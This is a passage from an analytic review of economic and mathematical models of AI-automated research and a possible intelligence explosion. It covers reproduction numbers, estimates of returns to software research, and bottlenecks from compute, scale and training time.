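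Uneven help within AI research can cause a growth spurt, and Cunningham and colleagues identify two ways in which this could happen.

In the "parallel algorithms" case, developing or running a model requires two processes, and AI speeds up only one of them. The arithmetic is the same as for a partly automated project. Suppose each process initially uses 50 units of compute. When AI first doubles the efficiency of one process, the total falls from 100 units to 75, and overall efficiency rises by 33 percent. The fifth doubling adds only 3 percent, and overall efficiency can never exceed twice its starting level.

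In the "low ceilings" case, a process has little room left for improvement. The paper's example is kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on chips. If a company's kernels use 50 percent of a chip's capacity, it can improve them by a factor of two at most. Other algorithms have become several orders of magnitude more efficient and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making an existing model cheaper to run. They expect it to help less with new model architectures, which are expensive to test. If they're right, the early acceleration will come disproportionately from research where progress is easiest to verify, and its size will be a poor guide to how long it will last. If AI later learned to speed up the slower kind of research too, progress would accelerate again.

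### Burtsev's reproduction number and finite frontier

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the reactor comparison from the earlier debate more exact. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a further improvement that is larger or smaller than the first. The answer depends on three quantities: how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, what fraction of that gain remains after testing and training and reaches the next model, and how much harder the next improvement has become. His reproduction number is the product of the first two divided by the third.

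For example, an improvement might be able to raise research productivity by 10 percent, but if only 60 percent of that benefit gets through, productivity rises by 6 percent. If the next improvement is 5 percent harder, the reproduction number is 6/5, or 1.2, and small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If the staff who check AI-written research fall behind and only 40 percent of the benefit gets through, the number falls to 0.8 and small gains fade, even though no model has become less capable.

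In Burtsev's basic model, more money or researchers speed up both the improvements and the rise in difficulty, so the reproduction number does not change. A company can therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or pass 1 with no visible change in pace, so he considers a rising benchmark score poor evidence about the feedback.

The reproduction number also need not stay above 1. The main version of his model has a frontier, the most that a research approach can achieve, and improvements become harder without limit as AI gets close to it. The number must therefore eventually fall below 1, which ends amplification. A new scientific idea could move the frontier outward and start another round. In Jones's equation, by contrast, difficulty rises by the same factor with each doubling and never stops progress.

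Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. His capability scale puts the present at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly broad human-level competence, at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the frontier at 1. He set AGI to arrive in 24 years if there is no feedback, in line with surveys of AI researchers. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

| Feedback in the simulation | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
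|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Just enough to amplify | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Even feedback far too weak to amplify itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the middle row, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, but the lead gained then persists.

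Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different outcomes rather than estimating them from data, so the years in the table are not forecasts. He also assumed the positions of AGI and superintelligence. Without feedback, the second step takes three times as long as the first only because he put superintelligence much closer to the frontier.

### How long one cycle takes

In Jones's equation, progress is continuous, so a better algorithm immediately adds AI researchers, who immediately work faster. In practice, a company has to test the algorithm and often train a new model before it gets any benefit, which can take months.

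Burtsev finds that this delay limits the speed of amplification. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 44 percent a year (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Extra research effort brings the company closer to this limit but not past it. Cutting the cycle to two months allows six rounds a year, so the same effect could almost triple in that time.

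Ord proves a more general result about the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many trips fit before that date. If the first trip takes half a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into one year. If the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so no gain per trip, however large, can produce a singularity. A singularity is also impossible if there is any minimum generation time. Training runs and tests probably have a minimum length, so Ord thinks strong feedback would by default make growth speed up without reaching a singularity.

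In the example with r = 1.25, suppose the company needs at least a month to train and test a successor, and no successor is more than twice as efficient as the model before it. Each doubling of efficiency would then be faster than the last for 39 months, during which efficiency would rise about 8,000-fold. After that, each doubling would take a month.

Ord describes a plausible path with several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can't fall further, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. During the second phase, each doubling would arrive sooner than the last, as in the strong reading of the central claim, but over the whole period the acceleration would amount to one very large speed-up.

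### Feedback across sectors

The models described so far hold the supply of chips fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, where research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. It also includes an economic feedback loop, where higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if the combined feedback within and between research and the economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

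Growth can accelerate when two sectors improve each other, even if neither could sustain acceleration alone. Suppose 1 percent better software raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.7 percent, and 1 percent better chips raise it by 0.4 percent. Suppose chip research responds in the same way, by 0.7 percent to chips and 0.4 percent to software. Each sector alone is below the threshold for acceleration, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both improve by 1 percent, the flow of improvements in each rises by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in the wider economy.

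Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. They report that the result holds despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advances fast enough.

The six-year figure depends on strong assumptions. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it provides no evidence about whether or when that will happen. The result on bottlenecks implies that the outcome depends on the speed of automation, which is disputed. The economic loop is likely to be slow. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculations partly because they expect larger economic loops to take longer than the software loop. They note that a version of the economic loop already operates within individual AI companies,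 where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

Burtsev applies similar mathematics to organizations. If laboratories learn enough from each other, the field can have a reproduction number above 1 even when every laboratory's own number is below it. In his simulations, an open group of laboratories with 20 percent less research effort than the reference case went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while a group of closed laboratories with more effort took 6.1 years. These parameters are also illustrative, but the result is relevant to the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky because it shows that easy copying can keep competitors close together and still accelerate the whole field.

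### Stretching the models beyond their data

The models have conditions of nearly the same form, whether they are framed in terms of elasticities or reproduction. Feedback has to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, and the threshold is 1. This similarity is weak evidence about AI, because any process that feeds its output back in has such a threshold, including Fermi's reactor. The models are mainly useful for identifying what to measure: the return to research, AI's contribution to total research effort, the fraction of improvements that reach the next model, the length of the development cycle and the remaining room for improvement.

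Researchers usually estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough estimate of r is 1, do not expect the method to work if AI makes that growth accelerate.

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, raises a more basic objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The standard models treat λ as constant however many researchers there are. Under that assumption, if doubling the staff from 1,000 to 2,000 speeds up progress by 40 percent, doubling it from a billion to two billion would too. A company with enough researchers could then make any discovery in however short a time it liked. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot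 factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test changes, usually over several rounds.

He proposes an extra ingredient, "parallelization technology", meaning tools that let many researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, these tools limit how many researchers a project can use. If they improve at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

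In Trammell's view, these tools have usually kept up with the number of researchers, so there is little historical data on what happens when they do not. The data also cover a narrow range. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or four- to ninefold in total. In the example with r = 1.25, the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold in three years, and a value of λ that fits the smaller increase may not fit one this large.

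The objection can also count in favor of an explosion. Automated researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. Trammell thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. AI researchers may also become more intelligent, not just more numerous. He still expects that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for one incomplete, especially as a guide to timing.

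The shape of the equations poses a similar problem. In Jones's model with AI researchers, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this follows from using a fixed power of A. Other equations fit the same early data but lead to fast growth without a singularity, and no finite amount of data is enough to determine which equation is right. For example, a process whose monthly growth rate was 10 percent, then 20, then 30, and kept rising in this pattern would never reach a singularity, though many readers of the economic models would conclude from those first three rates that one was coming.

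The equations also usually assume that better algorithms can substitute for more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past algorithmic advances have helped mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until the company has enough compute to exploit it, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would stall no matter how many discoveries its AI researchers made. But the past pattern may exist because researchers were looking for methods that worked at large scale, which they had good reason to do while companies kept adding compute.

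Trammell suggests an experiment that would help replace one of these assumptions with a measurement. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed time. The group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work would show where the ceiling is. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling can rise.

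## What past software progress says about returns to research

The return to research, r, in the growth models has to be estimated from evidence. No company has yet used AI to do all of its research for long enough to measure r directly, so economists estimate it from human research. They compare how fast a type of software became more efficient with how fast the research effort behind it grew, and assume that the same relationship would hold for AI researchers.

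### Dividing one growth rate by another

In Jones's equation, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort when efficiency grows at a steady rate. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 13 months, r is 13/9, or about 1.4.

The division can give a badly wrong estimate of r when growth isn't steady. For example, a team of constant size still makes discoveries, though more and more slowly. Its effort has a growth rate of zero, so the division gives an infinite r whatever the true value. The division overstates r when progress is slowing down and understates it when progress is speeding up.

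### Chess, where the data are best

The size of this error is clearest in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied the open-source chess program Stockfish using 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. The paper converted strength into efficiency by treating a gain of about 99 Elo points as equivalent to doubling computing power. It measured effort by the number of tests per day that the project ran on proposed changes to the program.

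Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and his co-authors instead fitted the whole equation to the data, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, 23 percent more tests a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, so efficiency could not have kept growing at 55 percent unless testing had grown faster.

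An r of 0.83 is just below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but only by about one standard error. The result also depends on the number of tests being a cause of progress. Volunteers may instead run more tests when the program is improving quickly, and the study could not correct for this. Tests also use computers, so they are more like experimental compute than like researchers.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

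For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on each subject. Because they had so little data, they used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the evidence. Their starting range for r was wide, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5.

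| Field | Growth in efficiency | r by simple division | Fitted r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (90% range 0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Logic-problem solvers | doubles every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
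| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the figure here refers to how much practice the system needs. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given fleet.

All four lower rows have central estimates above 1, but only the range for logic-problem solvers is entirely above 1. That row also has the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time combines another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Linear programming progressed much more slowly than the other fields but still has an r of about 1, because the number of people working on it also grew slowly.

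Epoch AI's article on these results, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. It also notes that the threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI systems, since that determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. The vision data concern training and the reinforcement learning data concern practice, so neither matches exactly.

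The fitted values of λ are another reason for caution. In three of the four fields, the central estimate is between 1.4 and 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones expected the rate to less than double. The estimates are too uncertain to refute him, but they show how hard it is to estimate the individual exponents from one growth rate, even if that rate narrows down their ratio.

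### The contrast with the wider economy

Software looks unusual compared with research in general. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared research effort in the American economy with total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Bloom's own method gave 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data.

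At r = 0.32, doubling the economy's productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort, whereas doubling efficiency at the central estimate for computer vision takes only 1.6 times as much. If AI research resembled research in the economy as a whole, AI researchers who only improved software would run into diminishing returns very quickly.

However, the American data provide weak support for the model. Erdil and his co-authors could not reject the possibility that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data contained only about as much information on λ and β separately as three years of unrelated data would have. This is hard to avoid because the steady growth that makes the division valid also makes the exponents hard to estimate separately. A forecaster needs λ as well as r to work out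 how sharply progress would accelerate.

### From raw figures to a forecast

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what these estimates imply for a company with fully automated AI research and a fixed stock of hardware. They started with computer vision, which they considered more relevant to leading AI systems than the other fields. They also noted a preliminary finding by Epoch AI that r was at least as high for language models.

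Eth and Davidson then adjusted the raw figures upward, mainly because efficiency data measure reductions in the compute needed to reach an old result and so miss methods that let a model do something no earlier model could. They therefore count software as having doubled when it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies of the same AI would. They estimated that efficiency doubles about twice a year and guessed that software, so defined, doubles about four times a year. Twice as many doublings for the same growth in research effort doubles r, so a raw figure of 1.4 would become 2.8. Their adjusted range was about 1 to 4.

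They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of hardware for experiments, while the scenario holds hardware constant. They concluded that self-sustaining acceleration from software alone was plausible, but that no one could be confident either way.

The two ends of this range imply very different rates of progress. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month and λ is 1. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the fourth takes eight months. At r = 2, each takes 29 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three and a half months. Progress could be fast for a while even below the threshold. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, AI software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months or so.

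The upward adjustment is the least secure part of Eth and Davidson's argument. Counting new capabilities is reasonable, but no historical series measures them in units of research output, so the guess of four doublings a year rests on little data. The choice of fields may also favour a high r, because researchers usually measure progress in fields where there has been some. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the types studied had seen essentially no efficiency gains over several decades.

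Later work often repeats these estimates instead of testing them. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* says that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 results. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, also takes an r of about 1.25 for software from Erdil's study, though none of the five fields had that value. It assumes a λ of 0.4 and divides that by 1.25 to get β. Agreement among these models about r is therefore not independent evidence.

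### Counting compute as research effort

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the supply of computers has grown even faster than the number of researchers. If some past progress came from extra experiments, an estimate based only on the number of researchers overstates how much they contributed.

From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew roughly 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute roughly 3.7-fold, while the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. In doublings per year, these rates are 1.2 for staff, 1.9 for compute and 1.6 for efficiency. With staff as the only input, r is 1.6/1.2, or about 1.3.

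Including compute requires an estimate of how much each input contributes. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should roughly equal its elasticity. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives compute a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a wider range of research costs, raises compute's share to about 75 percent. The midpoint of the two estimates is about two-thirds.

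Research effort then grew by (1.2 + 2 × 1.9)/3, or about 1.7 doublings a year. Dividing 1.6 by 1.7 gives an r of roughly 0.96 with unrounded inputs. Counting compute this way lowers r only modestly, from 1.3 to just under 1.

The larger reduction comes from assuming that AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays fixed. If compute accounts for two-thirds of effort, doubling the number of researchers produces only a third of a doubling of effort. The effective return is then a third of 0.96, or 0.32, far below the threshold. With compute's share at 59 percent, the result is 0.40, and at 75 percent it is 0.23. The same threefold cut would lower the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5.

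This calculation assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they reduced it as fast as they increased the number of AI researchers, the company could run proportionately more experiments on the same chips, and the full 0.96 would apply. Eth and Davidson argue that algorithmic progress has made experiments more efficient in the past, while Epoch AI warns that it may do little to reduce the compute they need. The calculation also assumes that extra researchers can always make up for some of the missing compute. If they can't, even an effective return of 0.32 is too high.

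### How fast are algorithms improving?

The calculation for OpenAI used a 3x yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is at the low end of current estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several of these estimates, mostly for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. Two statistical studies put the gain at about 3x a year. A third study got 6x with its main method, 10x with a more direct comparison of models and 20x with another statistical technique. A fourth had a median of 16x. The author's best guess for all stages of training is 10x, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The 700-fold rise from 2019 to 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated is equivalent to about 2.5x a year.

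Researchers reach these figures in two main ways. One is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it and measure how quickly their training compute fell. There are usually only a few such models, so one unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

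The other approach uses data from many models to fit an equation relating capability, compute and release date. It uses more of the data but needs stronger assumptions. One of the studies that found 3x a year assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, a critic calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

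OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did substantially better on a test of general knowledge. This simple comparison implies software progress of between 2x and 5x a year.

The table below shows what several of these rates imply for r, keeping the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute | Effective return with compute fixed |
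|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6x | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10x | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 20x | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.87 |

In the middle column, r passes 1 when efficiency rises by about 3.2x a year, so the model predicts self-sustaining acceleration at 6x but not at 3x. Moving from 3x to 10x only roughly doubles r, because r depends on the number of doublings in efficiency, and a tenfold gain contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold one.

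In the right-hand column, even 20x a year isn't enough. The rate would have to exceed 31x, which is within the wide uncertainty range but well above most central estimates. The treatment of compute therefore matters at least as much as the measured speed of progress.

But faster progress does not necessarily mean that research is more productive. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that work better at large scale, so companies may have achieved it by building bigger models rather than making many new discoveries. Partly for this reason, the author came to think an explosion driven by software alone was less likely, even though he raised his estimate of software progress.

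### Measuring progress and effort

Studies of algorithmic efficiency usually measure it as a residual, the part of AI improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. This residual also includes gains from better training data and from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. But training it required the larger model, and such comparisons usually leave out the larger model's compute.

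Effort is just as hard to measure. A count of people who publish on language models leaves out work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that produced "residual connections", a network design feature now used in language models. A count of one company's staff leaves out the research it learns from at universities and competitors. Since leading companies have probably grown faster than the wider research community, a broader count would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. But headcounts also leave out spending on training data and practice tasks, which now runs to billions of dollars. If that spending grew faster than companies' staff, a headcount understates the growth in effort and overstates r.

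The historical estimates also come almost entirely from a time when people did the research. AI researchers might be less original than people, or they might become more intelligent with each generation, and the estimates don't show how much either difference would matter.

Recent data have the opposite problem, because AI already does some of the work. Suppose a company's staff grows 2.3-fold in a year and AI tools let each person get 50 percent more done than the year before. Total research labour grows by about 1.8 doublings instead of 1.2. If efficiency triples over that year, the labour-only estimate of r falls from 1.3 to 0.9.

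## Do computing power, data and time hold research back?

The growth models' results depend on whether r exceeds 1, but most of the models assume that a company can put its extra AI researchers to use. Those researchers need chips to test their ideas, time to train new models, and data to train them on. If any of these runs short, a company could automate all of its research and speed up once, but then have to wait for more of what it lacks.

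### More researchers on the same chips

Machine learning is largely experimental. Researchers often can't predict whether a change will help, so they try it and measure the result. A company with a million AI researchers and no new chips would have far more ideas than it could test.

How much that would slow it down depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often use a formula that holds σ constant, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it is

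research effort = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The formula takes a kind of average of the two inputs, and ρ (rho) sets how far the scarcer one pulls the average down. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort. At exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), and every tenfold rise in labour multiplies effort by the same factor.

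The table below shows the factor by which research effort rises when a company adds labour but no compute, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| Case | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| Weak complements | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| Moderate complements | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
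| Strong complements | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The three middle rows are so similar with ten times the labour that a company would struggle to tell which one described it, but they differ widely with 1,000 times the labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies once AI can replace human researchers but the stock of chips stays fixed. If chips and labour are substitutes, growth is explosive if r exceeds 1, as in the simpler models. In the Cobb-Douglas case, r times the weight on labour must exceed 1. If they are complements, growth explodes only if new discoveries get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. These conditions describe growth that continues forever, so a company could still see a large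 acceleration before nearing the ceiling if the two are weak complements.

### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They inferred it from how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using 20 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

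They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow with a company's models, because results from small models may not carry over to large ones. They replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

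An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. That strong response to price implies a σ of 2. But suppose their training runs have also grown 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, which implies a σ of 0.

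The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because the estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 would make experimental compute nine times as large as training compute.

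The first estimate is also fragile because it depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 implies that compute and labour are complements, but this one is within about one standard error of 1. The second estimate stayed close to or below zero in all their checks. On the other hand, if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result so much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

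### Can experiments get cheaper?

Before that study, most of the argument relied on evidence from manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. They argued that at this value, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

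Davidson points out that the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold in the factory studies, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Studies covering longer periods also tend to find σ closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in weeks. The factory data also reflect the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

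He finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1. Limited compute would then do little to slow an explosion early on but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware.

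Several of these points rest on judgement. Davidson's view of the ceiling comes partly from conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower one. His claim that compute would limit progress only late also depends on what counts as a limit, since acceleration can end long before progress nears its maximum speed. One example uses the weak complements in the table, with an r of 3 and a λ of 1, and assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency while experiments still need as much compute as before. Progress then speeds up only until efficiency has risen 32-fold. At that point progress is about a third faster than at the start, and by the time efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, it has slowed almost to its starting pace.

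Davidson's best argument avoids this problem. As in the more favourable version of the OpenAI calculation, he supposes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs as fast as they multiply AI researchers. Doubling efficiency then doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, so acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1. In the example, progress would be ten times as fast after the 32-fold rise in efficiency, instead of a third faster. But the result is sensitive to how closely the two rates match. If labour and compute are complements and each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the compute an experiment needs by only half a percent, sustained acceleration eventually requires an r above 2.

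Better algorithms may also not reduce the compute that experiments need. If a useful test has to use, say, 1 percent of the compute of a company's largest training run, a company with fixed chips can run only a fixed number of tests, however good its algorithms are. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about any one company, which may have kept setting aside the same share of a growing budget for large tests.

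### Methods that need large training runs

A company with a fixed supply of chips can't enlarge its training runs either, and much past progress may have depended on larger runs. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace those gains to particular discoveries in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

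The researchers trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Most individual replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the modern components they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to only about 76 times, which left a gap of roughly 290-fold.

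Two changes whose value grows with scale could explain most of that gap. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute that leading models used in 2023 and estimate an advantage of about 350-fold. They attribute another factor of 3.7 to the "Chinchilla" rule, a guideline for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct.

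A software-only loop could stall because some measured progress comes from adding chips, which lets a company get more out of the transformer every year without discovering anything new. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models that share one design and differ only in training compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. When the company stops adding chips, this part of measured progress stops too, and AI researchers would have to replace it with new discoveries.

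Researchers might also find it harder to discover methods that work best at large scale, because such methods can look unremarkable in small tests and researchers may discard them. This counts against Davidson's hope that AI researchers could rely on smaller and smaller experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues report that pre-training efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Dividing these growth rates by OpenAI's staff growth, as in the earlier estimates, gives an r of about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at the frontier. A leading company whose stock of chips stopped growing would still be better off than a small one, because it could immediately benefit from any new method that needed scale. It would lose only the further gains from running old methods at ever larger scale.

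Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, and the essay concedes that this "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), thousands of times fewer than leading models have, so the 350-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Researchers have also put far less work into scaling up LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had looked for methods that change how performance improves with scale and found that such methods made a negligible contribution. But they fitted equations to published models, which grew larger over time, so it is hard to distinguish a new method from an old one run at larger scale. The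 controlled experiments are more direct evidence. Neither study covers the reasoning models that came later.

### Time to train

Eth and Davidson propose two ways a company could avoid or shorten the delay from training each new model. It could look for improvements that don't need full retraining, such as better software tools around an existing model or some additional training of that model. It could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training run.

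Suppose a training run takes four months and the company's algorithms then become four times as efficient. Another four-month run would produce a model equivalent to one trained with four times the compute, while a two-month run would produce the equivalent of twice the compute. If every cycle brings another fourfold gain and the company halves the training time each time, its runs take four months, then two, then one. Each new model improves on the last by less than it would if every run took four months.

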